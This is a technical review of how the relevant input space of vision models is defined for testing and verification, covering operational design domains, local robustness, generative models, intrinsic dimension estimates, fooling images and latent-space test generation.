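# Characterising the relevant input space of vision models for testing and verification

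## The set of images that matters and why pixel values do not describe it

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction about its content, such as the name of an object, the position of a runway or the distance to the car ahead. Before engineers put one into an aircraft or a car, they test it on example images, and sometimes they try to prove that it behaves correctly on a whole set of images. In both cases they must decide which images the model has to get right. The model's input space doesn't settle this, because it contains every array of pixel values of the right shape. The relevant input space, the part on which the model's behaviour matters, is far smaller, and nobody has found a way to describe it in terms of pixels.

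Even tiny pictures have an enormous number of possible pixel combinations. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels takes one of 256 grey levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Almost none of these arrays show anything. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, observe that most random greyscale images of MNIST's size look like static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call the resulting difficulty the "semantic manifold problem". The images that mean something for the task form a manifold (roughly, a curved surface) that is a tiny portion of the space of all pixel combinations, and a program that makes test images by altering pixels easily leaves it.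 Researchers have estimated the manifold's dimension, but the dimension alone is not enough to locate its edges.

The share of meaningful images shrinks further as resolution rises. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper, gives a counting argument for this. Doubling the height and width of an image of n pixels turns each pixel into four, three of them new. The three new pixels can take k = 256³ combinations of grey levels, but neighbouring pixels in a natural image resemble one another, so only a smaller number t of those combinations keeps the picture meaningful. The doubling therefore multiplies the meaningful share by (t/k)ⁿ. Even if half of all combinations were acceptable, going from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 would cut the share by a factor of about 10²³⁶.

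Ordinary software rejects unsuitable input by checking a precondition. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a square-root function raises an exception when given a negative number. A network has no such check, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns the name of an animal. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) treats a network's output on such inputs as undefined, like the value of a partial function outside its domain. On that view, a "failure" on static or on a picture of a car is a false report, and engineers waste their time trying to find and repair the fault.

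### Four meanings of "relevant"

Researchers use "relevant" for at least four sets of images. The first contains the images the system will receive in use. The second contains images from the data distribution, the probability distribution assumed to have produced the training images. The third contains valid inputs, which Riccio and Tonella define as images to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. The fourth contains images close to any of these that an attacker could supply. The sets overlap, but a result about one does not carry over to another.

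A runway detector's training images can differ from the images it receives in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared the 12,212 synthetic training images of LARD, an open dataset of landing approaches, with the limits on position and attitude that an aircraft is supposed to stay within while the system is on. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, fell within those limits. The rest belong to the training distribution, although the detector should never receive them in service. The synthetic images also lack fog and rain, which occur in real approaches, because the program that generated them could not render either.

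A camera can also record images that nobody can label. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that the markings on a runway disappear from far enough away, leaving an outline that hardly distinguishes it from a stretch of highway. Conversely, a digitally altered picture of a dog may look like nothing a camera would produce, even though any viewer can plainly see an animal in it. Riccio and Tonella therefore separate validity from realism.

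A further set of images comes from attackers, who can compute a faint pattern of noise that changes a network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. Riccio and Tonella note that such corruption seldom arises in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and they consider it more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Whether these images matter depends on how easily an attacker can reach the input. A website where anyone can upload a doctored file is more exposed than the camera in an aircraft's nose.

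The set of images on which the model gives correct answers is different from all of these. Dario and colleagues call it the model scope and describe it as purely theoretical, because finding it would require the true label of every possible image. A network can fail on images from its training distribution and succeed on some from outside it.

### A written domain does not pick out pixel arrays

Engineers usually begin with a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from the SAE standard on automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted it for machine-learning components. For the runway detector, Cappi and colleagues set ranges for six quantities. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and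 rolled by at most 10 degrees. They also required that only one runway have the aircraft in its approach cone and that this runway be fully visible.

An engineer with position data can check the six ranges immediately. For images, however, the domain became "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which Cappi and colleagues themselves call unexploitable. The description specifies where the camera is but leaves open most of what determines the pixel values, including the runway's surface, the season, the angle of the sun and the noise in the sensor. Two frames with the same six numbers can therefore differ at every pixel. The description also provides no test that someone could apply to an array of pixels. Dario and colleagues obtained their 64% from the position data stored with each image, and they could not check the weather condition because the files contained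 no weather information.

Some of the translation is possible. Standard projection matrices turn the aircraft's position into the position of the runway's corners in the frame, and Cappi and colleagues suggest replacing weather conditions with ranges of contrast and brightness. These conditions are necessary at best, since an image of static with the right contrast and brightness also satisfies the weather condition. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that it is unrealistic to specify "lane markings" formally through pixel colours, although it is easy to say that the system should estimate the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

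The written domain only approximates the real conditions that a system may encounter, which the standard ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. According to Cappi and colleagues, nobody can fully specify those conditions. They restricted their own system to clear daylight because the image generator could not render bad weather, and later added a second generator that removed the need for the restriction.

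### Testing, falsification and verification

The vagueness of the input set matters differently depending on what engineers are trying to establish. In testing they run the model on chosen images and compare the outputs with the expected ones, which yields evidence about those images. The other two activities start from a property: a statement that for every input x satisfying a condition P, the output N(x) of the network satisfies a condition Q. In symbols,

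for all x: P(x) → Q(N(x)).

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while its output violates Q. If the search fails, the property is still unproven. Verification tries to prove the property for every x. Many verifiers over-approximate by computing a set that contains every output the network could produce and perhaps some that it could not. If that whole set satisfies Q, the proof is sound, but if some of the set violates Q, the property may still be true. According to Mitra and colleagues, simulation and field tests work on full-scale systems but give no guarantees, while formal proof gives guarantees but struggles with large networks.

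P is hard to specify because nobody can write "x is an image of a digit" as a constraint on pixels. The usual workaround is to take an image x with a known label and let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. The property, called local robustness, is then that the label stays the same for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i. Local robustness remains the standard property for image classifiers in the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One of the competition's benchmarks uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 1/255, so each colour value can change by at most one step.

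This has advantages, because a change of one step cannot plausibly alter the true label and the permitted set is a box, the shape that verifiers handle best. But it covers almost none of the relevant images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the largest pixel difference between pairs of MNIST images of the same digit. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the closest pairs differed by clearly more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. The paper reports that verified neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of test images. The choice of distance explains part of this. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, which is nearly the greatest distance possible, though a person sees the same digit.

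*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that local robustness guarantees nothing for inputs that nobody considered, while global robustness requires the same stability at every point of the input space, including images of static. A useful classifier could not fully meet that requirement, because the label has to change somewhere between a 4 and a 9. The paper proposes counting only pairs of neighbouring inputs that are likely in the real world, which again requires a model of what is likely.

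Geng and colleagues tried to define the set of relevant images by the network's neuron activations. They recorded which neurons are on and which are off for nearly all training images of a digit, then proved, for the digit 1, that no input with that pattern receives another label. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit. But the proof covers the entire input space, and the pattern describes how this network responds rather than what the image shows, so noise that produces the same pattern also counts as a 1.

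### Networks that generate images

Another way to write P is to use a generative model, which learns from example images and makes new ones from a vector of numbers z. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The condition "x is a realistic image" then becomes "x is what the generator makes from some z in a given range".

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each of a small number of latent variables. The decoder rebuilds the image from a vector sampled using those values. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy while pushing the latent vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. After training, the decoder alone can generate new images from random vectors drawn from that distribution. VAE images tend to be blurred.

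A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator makes images from random vectors, and a second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its errors and the generator to increase them. The generated images are typically sharp, but this training does not force the generator to produce every kind of image in the training set, and it can end up producing only a few kinds that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

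A flow model is a chain of reversible steps between latent vectors and images. Reversibility requires the latent vector to have as many entries as the image has pixel values, so the model does not compress images, but it does give a probability density for any image. If f maps an image x to its latent vector z, then log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x and its determinant measures how much f stretches space there. Training raises this density for the training images. After training, an engineer can use the same formula to consider only images above a chosen density.

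A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a computer mixes an image x with random noise e in varying proportions, √a·x + √(1−a)·e with a between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, running the network at each step, often dozens of times or more. The resulting images can be sharp and varied, but each one requires a very long computation.

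Precision and recall measure how well any of these generators matches real images. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines both through the support of a distribution, the set of images that it can yield. Precision is the probability that a random generated image falls within the support of the real images, and recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the support of the generator. Low precision leads to counterexamples that no camera would record, while low recall means that a proof does not cover the real images the generator cannot make. GANs are reputed to have high precision and low recall, and VAEs the reverse. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for this, though Toledo and colleagues note that later VAEs have achieved higher precision than well-tuned GANs while keeping good recall.

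Precision and recall are harder to measure than to define, because nobody knows either support. Common methods estimate each support by drawing a ball around every sample image, large enough to reach its nearest neighbours. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) points out that both scores can equal 1 for very different distributions that share a support. This matters little for a proof over all latent vectors, which treats rare and common images alike, but it would mislead anyone estimating how often a system fails. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) describes a more serious problem for proofs. The balls inflate the estimated support, and the diversity scores then fail to rise when more real images ought to improve coverage. An engineer who trusts such a recall score may believe that a proof covers more of the real images than it does.

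### What a model of the inputs has to provide

Engineers who verify ordinary software often write an environment model, which describes the inputs that the program can receive. Toledo and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks and set three requirements for the model. It must be accurate about which inputs are feasible. It must be able to generate them, so that a reported violation comes with an image someone can look at. For verification, it must also have a form that the verifier can process, such as logical formulae or network layers that the tool supports.

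The kind of accuracy a model of the input space needs depends on what it must guarantee. If every counterexample must be feasible, the model must contain only feasible inputs, though it may miss some. A proof that covers every feasible input requires a model that contains them all, even if it also includes inputs that cannot occur. A learned generator usually misses some feasible inputs and includes some infeasible ones.

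The demands also conflict. An archive of photographs from service is accurate for what it covers but generates nothing new. A large diffusion model generates convincing images, but a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every denoising step, and the over-approximation grows in the process. A small VAE decoder suits the verification tools better but produces blurred images. One benchmark in the 2026 competition indicates what verifiers are now expected to handle. Its generators turn five numbers (a distance and four noise values) into camera images of a vehicle ahead, each 32 or 64 pixels square.

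## Measurements of natural images and of how networks respond outside them

A set of photographs has far fewer independent variables than pixels. In pictures of one face, for example, the pose, expression and lighting can vary, and each changes thousands of pixels together. The number of variables needed to describe a set of images is its intrinsic dimension. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface whose dimension is far lower than the number of pixel values. If the hypothesis is right, a compact description of the relevant input space would need only as many numbers as that dimension, and engineers could use it to choose the length of a generative model's latent vector.

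### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The usual estimates depend on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied an estimator that works backwards from the distances to d. For an image x, let Tⱼ(x) be the straight-line distance in pixel space to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. The estimate at x from k neighbours is

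m(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x)) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, …, k−1.

In high dimensions the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, so the logarithms are small and m(x) is large. Pope and colleagues averaged 1/m(x) over the images and inverted the result. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which may not be true of photographs.

With k between 3 and 20, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. Other estimators gave quite different answers on the same data, as Pope and colleagues report:

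| Dataset | Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | GeoMLE | TwoNN | Graph distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 96 | 11 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 93 | 9 | 8 |

They prefer the first column because of a test on images whose dimension they could cap. They used BigGAN, a GAN that generates images from 128 numbers, to make images of one dog breed with most of those numbers set to zero. The dimension of these images cannot exceed the count of numbers left free. With 10 free numbers, the first column's estimates settled around 10, while those from the other three methods were far off.

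The same test gave worse results in higher dimensions. The estimates at k = 10 were almost identical, about 32, for 64 free numbers and for 128. A second experiment suggests that the estimator was at fault, though the extra numbers may also have hardly changed the pictures. Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in a way that guaranteed a dimension of at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197, which they attribute to a shortage of samples. The ImageNet figure could therefore be far too low. The ordering of the datasets is more believable, since MNIST had the lowest estimate and ImageNet the highest at every k.

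Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses both the distances and the angles between neighbours. Its estimates for single ImageNet classes run from about 21 to 45 for koalas and from about 22 to 59 for butterflies, depending on the variant of the method.

### How probable different photographs are

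Knowing the exact dimension of the set of natural images would not show which images are common or how much space they occupy. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the probability density of individual ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale.

Guth and colleagues started from diffusion models, in which a trained denoiser gives the slope of the log density, or how the log density changes as the pixels change. The slope alone is not enough to compare the densities of two very different photographs, because there is no data between them from which to learn it. They therefore trained a network to output −log p for an image at any noise level, and matched its slope with respect to the noise level as well as the pixels. Very different photographs become alike once enough noise is added, so the network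 can compare their densities through their noisy versions. At the highest noise level, the distribution is close to a Gaussian with a known density, which fixes the absolute value of −log p.

To check the result, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images. The networks assigned nearly the same probability to each image, so the values depend little on which photographs were in the training set. The networks could still share an error, and Guth and colleagues do not guarantee that the values are close to the true probabilities.

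The average log probability gives an estimate of about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ natural images at this size, out of 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible arrays, or about one in 10⁴⁶⁸⁰. This is an effective size rather than a count of images inside a known boundary, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether a given array is a natural image.

The probabilities also varied widely, with the most probable of the 50,000 test images about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the least. This spread is much wider than in simple statistical models of images, where many independent parts contribute to the log probability and their variations average out, so typical images have nearly equal values. Photographs of a small object on a blank background had high probability, and those full of dense texture had low probability. Textured images still appear in a dataset because there are vastly more of them, and their number almost exactly makes up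 for the low probability of each one.

This is a problem for defining the relevant input space by a minimum density. A plain grey rectangle scored higher than any of the example photographs that Guth and colleagues plot beside it, though it shows nothing a person could label. A cut-off meant to exclude unlikely arrays would first remove real textures such as gravel and foliage. Lowering an image's contrast also raises its probability, so one can fade any photograph to grey and then fade in another without crossing a region of low density. At least in this model, the set of high-density images is therefore connected rather than split into separate regions for different objects.

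The spread also matters for generators. According to *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common realism score that compares summary statistics of image features, does not determine this spread, so a generator could score well and still produce the wrong mix of plain and textured scenes.

### Whether there is one thin surface

The same network yields a dimension for the neighbourhood of each image. Add noise of variance t to an image x to get y, then let the best possible denoiser produce an estimate x̂(y). Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension as

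d(x, t) = (1/t) · E‖x − x̂(y)‖²,

where E is the average over the noise. If plausible images near x form a flat surface, the denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the surface. It cannot remove the noise that points along it, because the result is another plausible image. Each direction along the surface leaves an error of about t, so dividing the total error by t counts those directions.

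Guth and colleagues found that the number of local dimensions covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096, the number of pixels, at noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² (with black as 0 and white as 1). If photographs lay on a single thin surface, this number would be roughly the same for all of them. Images of high probability had neighbourhoods of low dimension, while densely textured images could vary in nearly every direction. The number of dimensions also changed with the amount of noise. Results below a variance of about 10⁻⁵ are hard to interpret because image files store only 256 grey levels, but the number also varies at noise variances well above that.

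These results do not fit one surface of fixed dimension, but they don't directly contradict Pope's figures, because the two methods work at different scales. Pope's method relies on nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of an ImageNet photograph is usually a different photograph, far away in pixel space. Guth and colleagues examined changes too small to see as well as large ones. A generator with a short latent vector may therefore capture the large differences between scenes but miss most of the fine variation in grass or asphalt. How much this matters depends on whether the network under test responds to texture.

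### Confident labels for images of nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) provides the best-known early evidence of how networks respond to images unlike natural ones. It used an evolutionary search, which starts from random pixels, makes random changes and keeps the highest-scoring image for each class. Against a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, images of static that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

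The search was less successful on ImageNet, where the target was AlexNet, a 2012 design with an error rate of 42.6%. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in images of static was only 21.59%, though it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations when the search instead evolved a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas favour stripes, symmetry and repetition. Many of the resulting pictures contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier to put such images in a class of their own, but the search still found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

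Searching for images that a network scores highly shows that they exist but not how common they are. Measuring that would require counting the images that produce each output.

### Sampling a network's outputs over every possible image

*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated those counts for networks that separate handwritten 0s from 1s. Such a network outputs one number, the logit, which is high for a 1 and low for a 0. Drawing images at random does not work, because practically all of them give similar logits and the rare values never come up. Physicists have the same problem when they count how many arrangements of a system have a given energy, and they use the Wang-Landau algorithm to solve it. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the counts and uses it to move sampling away from outputs that are already well covered. The version with gradients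 works as follows.

1. Divide the range of logits into bins. For each bin, keep an estimate S of the logarithm of the number of images in it, and a tally H of visits. Set both to zero.
2. Take a current image x and compute, from the network's gradient, which pixel changes would move the logit towards a bin with lower S. Propose a new image x′ by favouring those changes.
3. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where S(x) is the value for the bin of x and q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The exponential favours bins with few images, and the ratio corrects for the steering in step 2.
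4. Add a fixed amount to S, and one to H, for the bin of whichever image is now current.
5. When the visits are spread roughly evenly over the bins, reset H, halve the amount added in step 4 and continue with the same S.

By the end, the differences in S approximate the logarithms of the ratios between the true counts. Liu and colleagues checked this on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, where a computer can enumerate all 2²⁵ possibilities, and the estimated histogram matched the enumerated one almost exactly. They have no proof that the combined method converges in general. Without the gradients, the original algorithm ran for about ten days and covered only logits from −55 to −53.

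For full-size MNIST images, Liu and colleagues sampled the input space of a small convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy. Most of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images received logits around −55, so the network classified them as 0s with very high confidence. The real test digits had logits between −20 and 12. Images with logits in that range are far rarer, by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰ at −20, but even there meaningless images vastly outnumber digits. Liu and colleagues looked through hundreds of sampled images and found no recognisable digit. They noticed that the background became blacker as the logit rose, and suspect that the network relies on it. The sampler had not converged for a larger network with 100% test accuracy, so they drew no conclusion about that network's counts.

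Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, turned the counts into a score. People rate sampled images from each bin between 0 and 1 for how well they show the target digit, which gives an average r(z) for logit z. If ρ(z) is the share of all images with that logit, the network's precision above a threshold λ is

Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summing over z ≥ λ.

Precision is the share of the images the network accepts as a 1 that really show a 1. Two convolutional networks, with test accuracies of 97.87% and 99.33%, had almost zero precision. A residual network trained with added noise did best, and raters gave its samples 0.83 to 0.90 at the highest logits. A simpler network came second with the same test accuracy, 99.95%, so test accuracy did not distinguish the two. A network with 93.34% accuracy at telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 also had almost zero precision. Automatic scoring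 with FID could not replace the raters, because it gave similar values to samples they rated near 0.9 and samples they rated 0.

A camera will hardly ever record the arrays that dominate the count, so near-zero precision over all arrays does not predict errors in service. The result does mean that, at least for these networks, an engineer cannot take a high score as evidence that an image belongs to the relevant input space. The published version, *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead describes the input space as "internet-scale data", which is closer to what a deployed model receives.

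### Attacks on and off the surface

Adversarial examples are images that attackers alter slightly to change a network's answer. A common explanation for them is that the alteration pushes them off the surface of real images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* with a dataset whose surface they knew exactly. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so every valid image came from a known formula.

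Stutz and colleagues let an attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then searched for the valid image closest to the altered one. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from the surface of valid images nearly at right angles. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the surface near each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result. Some of this is expected from the number of dimensions alone, because a random direction among 784 pixels has only about a quarter of its length in any given 50-dimensional space. They also argue that an attack raises the error fastest by leaving the surface, because a well-trained network has low, almost constant error along it.

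They then looked for adversarial examples on the surface by changing a generator's latent vector instead of the pixels. For real datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class so that the altered image would keep its true label. Such examples exist but were much harder to find. They look like ordinary variation, such as an 8 without its tail. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, most were not very realistic because the generators were not good enough.

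As Stutz and colleagues raised the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test errors fell and attacks along the surface succeeded less often, but ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. Adversarial examples on the surface thus behave like test errors found by deliberate search, while resistance to pixel attacks is a separate property that has to come from training against them. Other researchers, including Tsipras and colleagues, had argued that accuracy and resistance to attack conflict. Stutz and colleagues object that the toy example behind that argument lets the attacker change the true label, in which case the network's new answer is not a mistake.

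The later density measurements complicate the distinction between images on the surface and images off it. Letters on a blank background are the sort of image for which Guth and colleagues found few directions of change that lead to another plausible image. Around a densely textured photograph, nearly every small change leads to one, so it is less clear what leaving the surface means. The experiments on letters and digits may not carry over to such scenes.

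In a security claim, a proof that a network labels every natural image correctly would exclude attacks along the surface, but it would not cover natural images with a little noise added. To cover those, the property must require local robustness around every natural image, with the true label as the answer. This still leaves out the static of Nguyen and colleagues, which is not close to any photograph. Someone who can upload any file can submit this static, and because it has no true label, the only correct response is to reject it.

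## Searching a learned latent space for test images

A search that changes pixels freely tends to produce images that look like static, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images did. If the search instead changes the latent vector of a generative model, its results stay closer to the model's training images. Kang and colleagues built SINVAD, a program that uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to find test images for classifiers in this way. For MNIST, the latent vector has 400 entries, about half the number of pixels, so the results look like digits mainly because of how the decoder was trained, rather than because the search space is smaller.

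### The two searches in SINVAD

The simpler search is hill climbing, which makes one small change at a time and keeps the improvements. Its target is an image with a chosen level of surprise, a measure of how unusual the network's activations are compared with those for its training images. SINVAD computes surprise from the network's last hidden layer.

1. Start from a latent vector z, either a random one or the encoding of a test image.
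2. Add a random number from a standard normal distribution to one coordinate of z.
3. Decode z into an image, run the classifier on it and compute |s − t|, where s is the image's surprise and t is the target.
4. Keep the change if this difference has fallen, then go on to the next coordinate.

Kang and colleagues ran the same search directly on pixels for comparison. It reached the target surprise equally well, but the resulting images looked like static, while those from the latent search looked like digits. The surprise score alone therefore can't distinguish an unusual digit from noise.

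The other search looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. It starts from a test image x₀, called the seed, and gives each candidate image x the score

f(x) = ∞ if x receives the same label as x₀, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise.

Lower scores are better, so the search favours images with a new label whose latent vectors are close to the seed's. A genetic algorithm minimises the score. It creates a population of vectors by adding noise to E(x₀), joins the first part of one vector to the last part of another, adds a little more noise and keeps the vectors with the lowest scores. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) adds a step that resets some coordinates to the seed's values. This confines later changes to the coordinates that affect the label most, and the search converges much faster.

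The gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities averaged 0.06 on the generated MNIST images and 0.996 on ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the averages were 0.04 and 0.20. The search therefore finds the boundary between classes, which is what its score rewards, but an image on that boundary need not reveal a fault. For example, if a person can't tell whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, the classifier isn't wrong to choose either.

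SINVAD can also be used without a label for each image. In the original paper, Kang and colleagues changed the score to favour images on which two networks disagree, and compared a nine-layer network with VGG-19, a larger standard design, on photographs of house numbers. If many of the resulting images had grey backgrounds, for example, an engineer could suspect that one network handles grey backgrounds badly. Kang and colleagues call their results far from conclusive.

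Kang and colleagues had more success with a measure called the class escape rate. The search tries to turn images of one class into images that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class, and the escape rate is the share of attempts that succeed. To test the measure, they swapped some training labels between pairs of classes, such as 0 and 1 or spider and Siamese cat, and retrained the classifier. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the escape rate's correlation with the amount of mixing was 0.88 on MNIST and 0.83 on ImageNet-32, compared with 0.53 and 0.45 for the ordinary test error. Above 20%, the test error did about as well. This is better evidence of usefulness than the boundary images provide, because the researchers knew the fault and its severity.

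The quality of the VAE limits all of these searches. On MNIST, reconstructions deteriorated when the latent vector had fewer than about 10 entries, consistent with Pope and colleagues' estimate of 7 to 13 dimensions. Small VAEs turned one oddly written 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the design. On ten classes of ImageNet-32, a classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% on the original images to 59.5% on reconstructions from a very deep VAE and 32.6% on those from a simple one. Some apparent classifier failures on such images may therefore come from the VAE.

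### Generating the label with the image

SINVAD's VAE generates images without labels. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both take a class label as an extra input. To make a test, a program chooses a label, draws a random latent vector and decodes the two together. If the classifier predicts a different label, the program records a failure, unless it has already recorded one with the same chosen label and nearly the same vector.

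The latent vectors of real images only roughly follow the intended bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw can land in a region that no real image maps to. Byun and colleagues therefore trained a second VAE on the latent vectors of the first. The second VAE decodes a drawn vector u into a latent vector for the first, which decodes that into an image.

They compared random draws of u with a particle swarm, a search in which many candidate vectors move through the space and influence one another's direction. The swarm sought high values of

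C(u) = w₁ · (e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ · Σ e^(−uᵢ²),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The quantity σ is the classifier's uncertainty, which they estimated by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the answer varied. The second term favours vectors near the centre, where training images are dense. Each method ran until it had 1,000 failures, and a person then discarded images that were unclear or had the wrong label. Fashion-MNIST, the second dataset, contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

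| Dataset and method | Images generated | Time | Failures a person confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |

Random sampling was faster than the search and produced fewer images that people rejected. The search needed far fewer images, but estimating the uncertainty of each one took longer than generating more. People probably rejected more of its images because a classifier tends to be uncertain about images that show nothing clearly. Checking took people 1.7 seconds per MNIST image, or about 28 minutes for 1,000. This is longer than either method took to generate them, so saving checking time matters more than generating images faster.

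The MNIST generator may produce difficult digits less often than people write them. The classifier was right on 99.67% of the randomly generated images but only 99.15% of real validation images, even though the generated failures include some images that people rejected.

Byun and colleagues also trained generators on CIFAR-10 and on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. The FID of the generated images (lower is better) was 8.8 for MNIST and 23.9 for Fashion-MNIST, but 91.5 for CIFAR-10 and 157.7 for TaxiNet. They warn against comparing FID between datasets, but the CIFAR-10 reconstructions were also visibly poor, with many objects too blurred to recognise. The generators could not reliably make realistic images for CIFAR-10 or TaxiNet, so the paper gives no failure counts for either. The method thus worked on the two simple datasets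 but not on TaxiNet, the most safety-critical of the four.

### Sharper generators

GANs avoid the blur, and some have a control that trades variety for realism. StyleGAN2 first converts its random vector into an intermediate vector w, which then controls the layers that make the image. An operation called truncation pulls w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

At ψ = 1 nothing changes. Smaller values give more typical images, which raises the generator's precision and lowers its recall.

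Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects test images. For each starting vector, their main method blends in features of a rival class and uses binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the classifier's label. An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each starting vector until the image is acceptable. The simpler "first-flip" method lowers ψ in steps until the label changes, without blending. They collected 25 label-changing images per setting, and two people judged whether each still showed its original class. The table shows how many did, with the number of starting vectors tried in parentheses.

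| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | Adaptive ψ | First flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 (504) | 20 (455) | 15 (161) | 19 (499) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 (431) | 24 (392) | 22 (169) | 25 (93) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (275) | 17 (158) | 13 (255) | 16 (266) |

Truncation clearly helped on MNIST, where the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20. On CIFAR-10 the difference is four images out of 25, which could easily be chance. The adaptive version saved about two thirds of the starting vectors on MNIST but hardly any on CIFAR-10, so no setting is best everywhere. Truncation also reduced the average perceptual difference between the valid MNIST images, from 0.194 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A tester who truncates therefore gets fewer unusual images, and the unusual images may be the ones on which the classifier fails in service.

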